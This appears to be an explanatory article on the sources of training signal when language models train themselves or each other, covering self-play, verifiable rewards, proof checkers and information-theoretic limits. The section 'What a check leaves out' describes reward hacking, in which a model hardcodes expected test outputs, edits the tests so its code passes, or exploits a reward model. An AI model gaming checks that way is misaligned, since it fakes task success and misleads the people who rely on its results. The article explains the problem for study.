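# Where the first training signal comes from when AI systems train themselves or each other

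## What a training signal is and where one can come from

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Its behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. For years, people supplied nearly everything that training required: text to imitate, worked answers to copy, and judgments of which of two replies was better. Since about 2022, researchers have had models do more and more of this work. A model may write its own exercises or grade its own or another model's answers, and training then continues on the results.

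In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a loop of this sort from two copies of one language model. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and the other, the Solver, answers each problem ten times. The most common answer counts as correct, and training makes the Solver more likely to give it. Nobody writes a problem or checks an answer, yet a four-billion-parameter model gained 6.49 points on average across a set of mathematics tests. What separated right answers from wrong ones in the first round, before the Solver had learned anything from the loop, and did it come from people?

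### How training changes a model

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model. The developer starts with random weights, runs a very large collection of text through the model, and adjusts the weights to make each next token (a word or part of one) a little more probable. People wrote most of that text for reasons unrelated to AI, such as selling a bicycle or explaining algebra.

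Fine-tuning on examples continues the same procedure on a smaller set of demonstrations. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form, which uses a dataset of questions x, worked solutions c\* and answers y\*. Training minimises −log π(c\*, y\* | x), where π(c\*, y\* | x) is the probability the model gives to the solution and answer when shown the question. The model learns to imitate the demonstrations, so someone or something has to produce them first.

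Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model produces several outputs, a rule or a judge gives each a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from checking the final answer, and is usually 1 if it matches a known answer and 0 otherwise.

One widely used recipe, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each output with the others that the model gave to the same question. If output i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

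Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If three of five answers to a question match the answer key, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so the matching answers get an advantage of about +0.8 and the other two about −1.2. Training then makes the matching answers more likely and the other two less likely. If all five matched, every advantage would be zero, and the reward on this question would not change the model.

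A training signal is any information that changes a model's weights so that some outputs become more likely than others. The next word of a web page is a training signal, and so is a demonstration. A reward is one only if it differs between the outputs in a group.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that its developers trained further on reasoning text from a stronger teacher. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) includes it among the models tested.

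### The five inputs of a training loop

Every loop in which AI systems train themselves or each other needs starting weights, tasks, candidate outputs, judgements on those outputs, and a decision about when to stop or which version of the model to keep. People can supply any of these. They contributed to more of R-Zero's inputs than the phrase "from Zero Data" in its full title suggests.

Its starting weights come from existing base models, mainly from the Qwen3 family, and carry whatever pretraining left in them. The Challenger produces the tasks from a human-written prompt, which casts the model as "an expert competition-math problem setter", lists fields from algebra to statistics, and asks for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Other loops take even the tasks from outside. Zhang and colleagues trained without answers but took their problems from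 DAPO-Math-17K, an open mathematics dataset for reinforcement learning.

In ordinary fine-tuning, a person may write the candidate outputs too. In R-Zero, the Solver generates them, but its prompt requires it to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Without this format, a program would struggle to count which answer was most common.

A verifier is whatever decides whether an output is correct, which can be a program, a proof checker, a person or a model. Ordinary RLVR compares the output with an answer key. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) divides rewards that don't need an answer key into intrinsic and external ones. An intrinsic reward, such as R-Zero's majority vote, uses only the model's own outputs or probabilities. The vote also sets the Challenger's reward. If p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, the Challenger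 earns 1 − 2|p − ½| for a problem, minus a penalty if the problem resembles others in the batch. The first term peaks when five of the ten answers agree and falls to zero when all ten do. Problems enter the Solver's training set only if between three and seven answers agree. People chose the formula, the penalty and the cut-offs.

Even when the reward uses no correct answers, the decision about when to stop training may depend on them. Zhang and colleagues found that every label-free method they tried eventually collapsed, with accuracy on validation problems breaking down as training went on. They therefore stopped each successful run at its peak validation accuracy and tested that version of the model. Measuring validation accuracy requires correct answers, so they still relied on labels to choose which model to keep.

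### Records, labels and specifications

People contribute records, labels and specifications to these inputs. Human records are text, code, images or games that people produced for other purposes and that a model trains on, such as a forum post on the quadratic formula. Human labels are demonstrations, correct answers or preferences that people produce for training, such as an annotator's tick beside a solution. Human specifications are the rules, reward functions, test programs, written principles and prompts that people use to define what counts as good, such as a line of code that awards a point when two answers match.

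A system described as using "zero data" can do without labels and still depend on records. R-Zero trains without human labels, but it relies on several specifications and, through its pretrained weights, on a vast quantity of records. *Absolute Zero*, which uses a Python interpreter as judge instead of a vote, takes no tasks or answers from outside, but it also starts from a pretrained model. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), "zero" has a still narrower meaning, that humans annotated none of the training tasks. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) presents a technique that "dispenses with training from data entirely", but the technique begins after pretraining, which the paper's introduction describes as the stage in which a model absorbs vast amounts of information. *G-Zero* (2026) describes systems "completely independent of human ground truth", and its reward does come from inside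 the model. But "ground truth" here means labels, and the language model at the start of the loop still owes its abilities to human records.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes the strictest case so far, in which no natural text, image or sound is used in any weight update. It starts with two small networks with random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs in a minimal programming language, a machine runs them, and the learner practises predicting the bytes they output. The generator gets a reward when training on a program's output would push the learner's weights in roughly the direction they have recently moved. This reward favours material that extends what the learner has shown it can learn, and is small for random noise.

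People still influence this loop. Cowsik and colleagues chose the reward after trying several at small scale, so it is a human specification. They also chose the learning rate and similar settings that gave the lowest average prediction error on a collection of web text and on DNA, so human records helped decide which models they kept. They acknowledge this as "limited leakage". It conveys far less information than pretraining would, and their models, all below 25 million parameters, still had to acquire their skill at prediction from the generated programs.

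Huang and colleagues tested how much two human specifications, each a few lines long, contributed to the results of a four-billion-parameter model. Removing the instruction to write mathematics from the Challenger's prompt hardly changed the model's score on the MATH benchmark (79.2% against 79.6%). Switching off the filter that discards problems with too much or too little agreement had a larger effect, lowering the model's average on general reasoning tests from 31.15 to 26.69.

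### Who produces the outputs and who judges them

Four terms recur in this literature. In self-training, a model learns from its own outputs, selected by some rule. In self-play, copies of one model act as opponents, or as a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) traces the language-model version back to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate another model's outputs. In AI feedback, the model in training produces the outputs and a model, which may be a copy of it, judges them. For example, in Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model chooses between two replies according to a written principle.

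| Method and example | Starting weights | Tasks | Candidate outputs | Judgements | Stopping or choice of version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training: Zhang and colleagues, version with a length penalty | Qwen3-8B | Problems from an open dataset | The model's own solutions | A formula that favours shorter solutions | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
| Self-play: Huang and colleagues | Two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base | Problems from the Challenger | The Solver's answers | Most common of ten answers | Step 45 in the main results |
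| Distillation: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | A Llama 3.1 model | Questions that the developers put to the teacher | The teacher's reasoning text | Whatever text the developers kept counts as correct | Developers' choice |
| AI feedback: Constitutional AI | A model already trained on human preferences | Prompts from people and from models | Pairs of the model's replies | A model's choice under a written principle | Developers' choice |

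These categories overlap, and authors define them differently. R-Zero is self-play in its division of roles, but the step that updates the Solver is self-training. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, split a loop into proposer, solver and verifier, and argue that when a stronger model proposes and verifies for a weaker one, the result is distillation, not self-evolution. By the definitions above, a stronger model that only judges is giving AI feedback. Under either name, knowledge enters the loop from an outside model. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, use "self" much more broadly, allowing teacher models, verifiers and reward models as long as the loop runs without continuing human labour. A loop could meet that definition even if all its information about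 what makes a good answer came from people before it started.

### The initial signal

Yang and colleagues envision people who "only bootstrap the system", and the initial signal is part of that bootstrapping. It is the information used to distinguish better outputs from worse in the first round of a loop, when no earlier round has trained a judge. The definition is limited to the first round because later signals can derive from earlier ones. If round one trains a reward model and round five uses it to score answers, the scores are a training signal in round five, but the model learned about good answers from round one's data, so the search for a source has to go back to that data.

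R-Zero's first training signal comes from the base model's pretraining and from a rule that Huang and colleagues chose. The first Solver is the base model, and on problems within its reach, a base model tends to give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. It acquired this tendency in pretraining, and therefore largely from human records. Using GPT-4o in place of an answer key, Huang and colleagues found that 79% of the majority answers from the first iteration were correct. With Gemini as the checker, the figure was 71% on a different sample, so both numbers are approximate. The rule treats agreement among the Solver's answers as correctness, which turns the model's tendency into a reward. Without the human records behind that tendency, agreement would not indicate that an answer was correct.

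The same reward formula can provide a training signal for one model and none for another. Zhang and colleagues compared five formulas. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct deteriorated from the start under all five, while Qwen3-8B improved under four before collapsing. None of the formulas refers to a correct answer, so whatever made them useful was in Qwen3-8B's weights. The comparison cannot show which stage of training put it there, because Qwen3-8B had gone through extensive training after pretraining.

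The quality of the initial signal cannot by itself determine where improvement stops. As R-Zero's problems got harder, the share of majority answers that GPT-4o confirmed fell from 79% to 63% over three iterations, and the four-billion-parameter model's mathematics average dropped from 49.07 at step 45 to 46.52 at step 60. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that methods that reward the most frequent answer follow a similar course, often helping early and collapsing with prolonged training. It also reports that the collapse grows with the number of training problems, even though adding problems changes neither the reward rule nor the starting weights.

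Unlike a majority vote, a Python interpreter does not become less accurate as tasks get harder. But if every candidate the model produces is wrong, the interpreter correctly scores them all 0, so all the advantages are zero and the loop has no initial training signal.

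## Games, program tests and proof checkers as the source of reward

In the board game Go, the attempts cannot all fail, because one player wins even if both place stones at random. The rules can therefore supply reward from the first game onwards, without anyone having to provide an example of a good move.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DeepMind's original AlphaGo combined self-play with learning from 30 million positions in games between human experts, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games.

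### AlphaGo Zero from random weights

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which combines one neural network with a search procedure. Given a board position s, the network outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of the result for the player to move, between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). Training starts from random weights, so at first p and v are unrelated to which moves are good and who is ahead.

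The program doesn't play directly from p. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in 1,600 simulations and takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and steps forward, always choosing the move a with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a). Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached after that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has seldom tried:

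U(s, a) = k · P(s, a) · √(total visits to moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through it, and k is a constant. When a simulation arrives at a position that the search has not yet examined, the network evaluates it, and the new value enters the average of every move on the path. After the last simulation, the search converts the visit counts into a fresh set of move probabilities, π. Moves that kept looking good on closer inspection have more visits, and so a higher probability in π than in p.

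The program picks its move from π. The same network then plays the other side in the same way, until both sides pass, one resigns or the game reaches 722 moves. The rules determine the winner. Every position in which the eventual winner was to move gets the result z = +1, and every position in which the loser was to move gets z = −1. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

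The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. If the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search gives them 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the term is 1.23. It falls to its minimum of 0.80 when the network matches the search exactly. The last term penalises large weights, which guards against overfitting, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains.

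In the first round, nearly all the information about Go comes from z, the game result. The search averages the network's own value estimates, v, and while those are random it adds little information, except where a simulation reaches the end of a game and the rules score the final board. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) gives the general condition: search improves on the current moves as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. Learning therefore has to begin with the game results. Training on them makes v slightly informative, presumably first for positions near the end of a game, where the outcome is almost certain. The search's move probabilities, π, then become slightly better than the network's own, p. Training on π improves p, and the next round of games is a little less random.

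Game results are a crude signal. A winner's blunders get z = +1 along with its good moves, and each result carries at most one bit of information. But players lose more often after a blunder than they otherwise would, and this difference becomes detectable over the 4.9 million games of the first training run.

Silver and colleagues measured how much search adds by comparing the finished program with its own trained network playing alone, without looking ahead. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055 and the full program 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. Because the gap is so large, the search can keep supplying better moves for the network to imitate long after the network has surpassed any human teacher.

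After three hours of training, the program greedily tried to capture stones, as human beginners do. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate moves from a database of human games. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within a day.

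In the early 1990s, long before AlphaGo Zero, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon reached master level by playing against itself and learning to estimate the value of each position. It used temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the next one and, at the end of the game, towards the actual result. But people had designed some of its inputs by hand to represent features that matter in backgammon, whereas AlphaGo Zero's only input was the positions of the stones.

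AlphaGo Zero needs the rules during search to work out which position follows each move. DeepMind's later program MuZero learns its own model of what follows, so it can plan without the rules. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as searching through these "learned latent dynamics". The actual game still runs under the real rules, which decide who has won and therefore determine MuZero's reward.

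### Why an equal opponent helps

If AlphaGo Zero had trained from the start against a champion, it would have lost every game. The result z would have been −1 for all its positions, so the network could have fitted the data perfectly by predicting defeat everywhere, and no move would have looked better than any other. A hopelessly weak opponent would have caused the same problem, because the network could have predicted a win everywhere. If the program wins with probability q, the variance of z is 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when q is one half and only 0.04 when q is 0.99.

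When a program plays against a copy of itself, q stays close to one half at every stage because the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. R-Zero, by contrast, needs a reward formula to steer its Challenger towards problems on which the Solver's answers split evenly. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the result of self-play as a cycle in which a stronger player produces better games, which then train a more accurate network.

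Each new version of AlphaGo Zero played 400 games against the best version so far. To prevent steps backward, the new version took over producing training games only if it won more than 55% of them. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped this test. Their program, AlphaZero, always plays against its latest version, and it learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with one algorithm. It generated 44 million games of chess in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. In 100 games against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Against the shogi program Elmo, it won 90 games, lost 8 and drew 2.

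Equally strong players can still repeat the same opening moves, which would leave most of the game out of the training data. AlphaGo Zero therefore chooses each of its first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often the search visited it, and adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search. In chess, strong players also draw often, and if every game were a draw, scored 0, the results would contain as little information as if every game were a loss.

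### What people supplied to the game programs

No human game changed the weights of AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero. People nevertheless contributed a good deal:

- **The rules.** A program lists the legal moves, works out the position after each one, recognises the end of the game and scores it.
- **A scoring convention.** The usual ways of scoring Go are not well defined if play stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. During training AlphaGo Zero used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a machine can apply to any final board.
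- **The form of the input.** The network receives the board as a grid. AlphaGo Zero also exploits the fact that a rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original. AlphaZero doesn't, since chess lacks this symmetry.
- **Limits and settings.** AlphaZero's developers ended overlong games of chess and shogi as draws, at a limit that depended on typical game length. They also scaled the random noise to the typical number of legal moves.
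- **The network design.** Silver and colleagues took AlphaGo Zero's from the best image-recognition systems of the time.

Humans wrote almost all of these specifications, which don't explain how to play well but do define winning. That was enough for training because the definition determines the result of every game with almost no computation. Few human activities have a rule that determines success so easily.

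### From filtered answers to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward for a mathematics problem comes from checking the model's answer against an answer key, rather than from the result of a game. For programming tasks, it comes from running the model's code on a set of tests.

Researchers began by filtering a model's own solutions for correct ones. In STaR (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, fine-tuned it on the attempts that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. Where the model failed, they gave it the right answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led there. ReST-EM, by Singh and colleagues, also alternates between generating solutions and training on those that pass a right-or-wrong check. Both methods train the model to imitate its successes,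 while Group Relative Policy Optimization also uses failures directly.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used this recipe on a large scale to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The developers skipped fine-tuning on worked solutions, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

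Reward = accuracy reward + format reward.

For mathematics, the accuracy reward depends on whether the answer in a designated place, such as a box, is correct. For competition programming, it depends on how the compiled program performs on a fixed set of test cases. The format reward depends on whether the model puts its reasoning between one pair of tags, as the prompt template instructs. Neither reward measures the quality of the reasoning.

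Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The developers tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The model's average accuracy on single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes 71.0% for single attempts, from a different version of DeepSeek's report.) The model's reasoning also grew much longer, and it began to re-examine its own steps, although it was not rewarded for either. Length also depended on the limit the developers set for each attempt. When they doubled that limit after about 8,200 steps, both accuracy and length jumped.

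The "Zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero refers to the absence of demonstrations. People had still written the competition problems, the answers and the test cases. The model started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a large amount of mathematics and code. The web pages in that text contained many answers that OpenAI's models had generated. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this pretraining enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could then select.

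### AlphaProof and the Lean checker

A proof checker can verify a proof that no mathematician has seen before because it examines the argument itself, whereas an answer key covers only problems that someone has already solved. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a user states a theorem and builds a proof from small commands called tactics, each of which changes the list of remaining goals. Once no goals remain, a core program called the kernel checks that the whole proof is valid, from the axioms to the conclusion.

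In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof, a system that treats theorem proving much as AlphaZero treats a board game. The list of remaining goals serves as the board, and tactics serve as the moves. A network with three billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a tree search explores the options. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. If a proof splits into two parts that need three and seven tactics, the score is −7, because only the longer part counts.

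A system for proving theorems needs a large supply of theorems, whereas Go always begins from the same empty board. People have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language. Hubert and colleagues therefore used a version of Google's Gemini model, fine-tuned on human and synthetic data, to translate about one million ordinary-language problems into about 80 million formal statements.

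Many translations must have been unfaithful. Leaving out a condition, for example, can turn a true theorem into a false claim. This did little harm to training, because AlphaProof chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean can check a disproof as strictly as a proof. A mistranslated statement could therefore still be used for training. This method has part of the advantage of a two-player game, where one side's failure is the other's success, but it doesn't guarantee a winner, because attempts at both the proof and the disproof can run out of time.

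Lean's kernel checks that a proof is valid for the formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what the problem's author meant. People have to judge that, and it matters a great deal when someone wants the answer to the original question. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on benchmarks that people had formalised by hand.

AlphaProof's main training phase used as much computing as one of Google's AI chips would do in about 80,000 days, spread over many chips. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the competition. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry. Together they scored as many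 points as a silver medallist, but they needed days of computation.

### The cold-start problem

AlphaZero started from random weights, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaProof did not. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then n attempts contain at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A checker gives a training signal only to a model that sometimes succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1.6% when p = 0.001 and 81% when p = 0.1.

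If every question were as hard as the first case, DeepSeek's 32 questions per step would yield, on average, one question with a success every two steps. The other 63 questions would contribute nothing through the accuracy reward. More attempts help only slowly, since at p = 0.001 it takes 693 attempts to have a 50% chance of at least one success. The signal also fades when questions are easy. A model that is right 99% of the time gets all 16 attempts right in 85% of groups, and the accuracy reward then doesn't distinguish between those attempts.

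DeepSeek-V3-Base was comfortably between these extremes. Its initial average on AIME was 15.6%, and if it had that chance of solving every problem, 93% of groups would contain at least one success. In practice some problems would have been easy for it and others hopeless, but it still had plenty to learn from. A network with random weights would produce strings of unrelated tokens, so its chance of solving any such problem would be practically zero. The same kind of network can begin to learn Go because it only has to beat another random player, whereas a proof has to be correct however weak the prover is.

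**Easier tasks** raise p directly. A model that solves an Olympiad problem once in a thousand attempts may solve a simpler version once in ten, and what it learns from that version may help it solve the original. When ordinary search fails on a problem, AlphaProof generates a large set of variants, such as simplifications and generalisations, and trains on them before trying the original again. On past Olympiad problems and on university-level competition problems, this used hundreds of chip-days per problem and solved 15 percentage points more of the test set than a search of 12 chip-hours per problem. The variants also have to be close enough to the target for success on them to carry over, which no proof checker can determine in advance.

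**Demonstrations** raise p by imitation. Before reinforcement learning, AlphaProof trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples pairing a proof state with the tactic a person used next. The examples came from Mathlib, a library of proofs that mathematicians wrote for their own purposes. So the loop's first successes depended on human records, even though Lean checked the proofs.

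Demonstrations can also make a model worse at what the checker measures, at least for a time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the developers first fine-tuned the later model, DeepSeek-R1, on a few thousand examples in a more conversational style. After this fine-tuning, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 77.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the lower score to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the model's score to 74.0%.

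Demonstrations can also come from game-playing programs. Molfetta and colleagues trained programs similar to MuZero on board games and recorded the preferred move, the main alternatives and the likely replies from their searches. They replayed each record under the rules of the game, discarded any that didn't reproduce, and turned the rest into written reasoning for a language model to imitate. The win rate of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, rose from 15% to 45% in games it had not trained on, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The records contain no mathematics beyond counting pieces and moves, so the gain in mathematics probably came from better use of what the model had learned in pretraining. The size of that gain also varied with the base model.

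**Partial credit** lets attempts that all fail receive different rewards. DeepSeek's format reward is an example. Suppose 16 attempts all reach the wrong answer, but 12 of them use the tags correctly. The accuracy reward is the same for all 16, while the format reward gives the 12 an advantage of about +0.6 and the other four about −1.7. This trains the model to use the tags, but not to reach the right answer. Credit for passing some of a program's tests is closer to the real goal but has the same weakness, because the tests that are easiest to pass may have little to do with the hard part of the task. Partial credit helps only if the attempts that earn it are closer to a solution.

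### What a check leaves out

Checks differ in how much of the task they cover. Lean's kernel examines every step of a proof, while an answer key checks only the final answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right with probability 0.001, and 1.6% of groups of 16 blind guesses contain at least one correct answer. If only one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9, against −0.3 for each of the others. The formula therefore gives a lucky guess the same large weight as a rare success from sound reasoning. Lucky guesses matter less as a model improves, because sound reasoning produces the right answer repeatedly and guessing doesn't, but on problems beyond the model's ability they may be the only attempts that earn a reward.

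Program tests lie between these two cases. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the tests try it on three lists. A program that stores the three expected results and returns the matching one passes every test without sorting anything, and it earns the same reward as a real sorting function. If the model finds this trick more often than a real solution, training will make the trick even more common. Adding tests makes the trick longer and harder to find by chance, but a finite number of tests can't cover every possible list. A model that can edit files can also pass by changing the tests.

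In reward hacking, a model gets a high reward through a shortcut without doing the intended task. DeepSeek's developers had seen this in large-scale training with neural reward models, which are networks trained to score outputs, so they used only fixed rules to reward reasoning. Rules are harder to exploit because they don't have the odd blind spots of a trained network, but they still depend on the quality of the tests and answers people supply.

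Some tasks have a reliable check that is too slow to use often in training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the developers used little reinforcement learning for software engineering because each evaluation was slow, and that the finished model was not much better at these tasks than DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built on the same base. AlphaZero could play 44 million games in nine hours partly because scoring a finished game takes almost no time.

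Other tasks, such as writing a good letter, have no formal check, and skill at checkable tasks only partly carries over to them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model compares replies to everyday requests, DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 24.7. DeepSeek-R1, which was also trained on general tasks, scored 87.6.

That additional training needed a different source of reward. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes a method that marks answers right or wrong when a task has a reference answer, and uses a trained language model to score answers to open-ended tasks from −5 to 5. Similarly, for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of replies that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. The final training stage had 1,700 steps, and the developers used preference-based rewards only in the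 last 400 because they found that with more steps the model could begin to exploit the reward model. For tasks without any reliable signal, they had people write or annotate examples for fine-tuning, and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

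## Whether a closed loop can gain information

The rules of Go, an answer key and Lean's kernel are all external to the model they help train. Without any such external check, a model learns only from text that it wrote and judged itself, and a short argument from information theory seems to show that it can learn nothing new this way. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) states the argument formally and uses it to explain why training on a model's own output often fails. If the argument held without exception, self-training could rearrange the information people had put into a model but never add to it.

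### The argument for dependence

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's weights depend only on its training data, the training code and chance, such as the random order of the examples.
2. When a model writes its own training data, those data depend only on its current weights and chance.
3. Processing data cannot add information about the world that the data did not already contain.
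4. Therefore a model that trains on its own output learns nothing new about the world.

The claim about processing is a theorem, the data processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Let X be the part of the world that the model should learn about, D the training data and Z the trained weights. If nothing about X can reach Z except through D, then

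I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

Suppose a town has one of four possible populations, all equally likely, so learning the right one would provide 2 bits of information. A document in the training data rules out two of them, which provides 1 bit. A model can write a thousand essays about this document and take a vote, but its best guess will still be right only half the time. Training on the vote would make the model more confident in its guess without making the guess more likely to be right.

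The proof takes two lines. The information that D and Z together carry about X splits up in two ways:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z).

The term I(X; Z | D) is the information the weights give about X to someone who already has the data. It is zero because the weights are connected to X only through the data. So I(X; Z) equals I(X; D) minus a quantity that is never negative. Chance doesn't change this, because a coin toss that settles which of the two remaining populations the model outputs is unrelated to the town.

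Li and colleagues apply the inequality to every round of self-training. The weights Zₜ produce text, and the text produces the next weights, so

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ).

At best, the information stays the same. They argue that in practice it falls because each round trains on a finite sample and fits it imperfectly, and that model collapse is the result. They also describe repeatedly retraining a judge model on its own verdicts. The judge had to infer from a conversation what a good reply should contain. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer in every round until it rejected nearly all of them. They give no figures. The inequality is compatible with this drift but doesn't predict it, since it is equally compatible with a judge that grows steadily more lenient.

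### Where to draw the boundary

The premise about weights is hard to dispute as long as "data" covers everything people put in. Training code can contain a lot of information about the world or a game. A program that scores Go boards contains the rules of Go, so the inequality applies only if D includes those rules.

The premise about self-generated data is false for many loops that people describe as self-training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on its own attempts, but the answer key that selected among them did not depend on its weights. Li and colleagues call such an input an external signal, S. With it, the bound becomes

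I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ).

The extra term is what the signal reveals about X to someone who already knows the weights. It is zero for R-Zero's majority vote, because the vote depends only on the two models' weights and on chance. It is positive for an answer key as long as the model still gets some answers wrong. Chance is useful with an answer key in a way that it isn't in a closed loop, because random sampling produces varied attempts for the signal to select from.

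Li and colleagues also count a fixed judge model as an external signal because it doesn't change as the model trains. But a saved copy of the starting model shouldn't count, because everything in the loop still derives from the starting weights, so no later version can contain more information about X than they did. The saved copy can prevent drift and restore something that a later round lost. To raise the bound, the judge needs information that the starting model lacked, for example from different training data.

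Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, seems at first to contradict all this. He argues that a closed system can improve far beyond its initial data if its feedback is informative and stays in line with what an outside observer wants, its experience is varied enough, and it has enough computing power. He imagines a system with a model, a proof checker, a collection of conjectures and a growing store of lemmas. The model earns a point for each new proof that the checker accepts. Over time it learns to break theorems into reusable steps, and eventually it proves the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem connected with the distribution of prime numbers.

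The two papers differ mainly in what they count as part of the loop. Schaul includes both the model and the checker and calls that system closed, while Li and colleagues include only the model and treat the checker as external. On either view, someone has to supply the checker. Schaul grants that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty, but in 2024 he judged that no existing way of training language models had good enough feedback for a closed system working in ordinary language.

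But redrawing the boundary doesn't remove the puzzle in his example. A proof checker is a small program that contains the rules of logic, but no proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stored in it. If the system found one, where would the information have come from?

### Contingent facts and consequences of rules

A town's population is a contingent fact, meaning that it could have been otherwise. No rule implies it, so somebody has to count. The truth of a theorem, the product of two numbers and the best move on a Go board all follow from rules, so an ideal reasoner who knew the rules would have no uncertainty about the answers. Mutual information measures the reduction of uncertainty, so for this reasoner it is zero both before and after the calculation, and the data processing inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. This places no limit on what a real model can learn by working things out, because the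 inequality ignores the computation needed to derive the consequences of rules, which is the whole difficulty.

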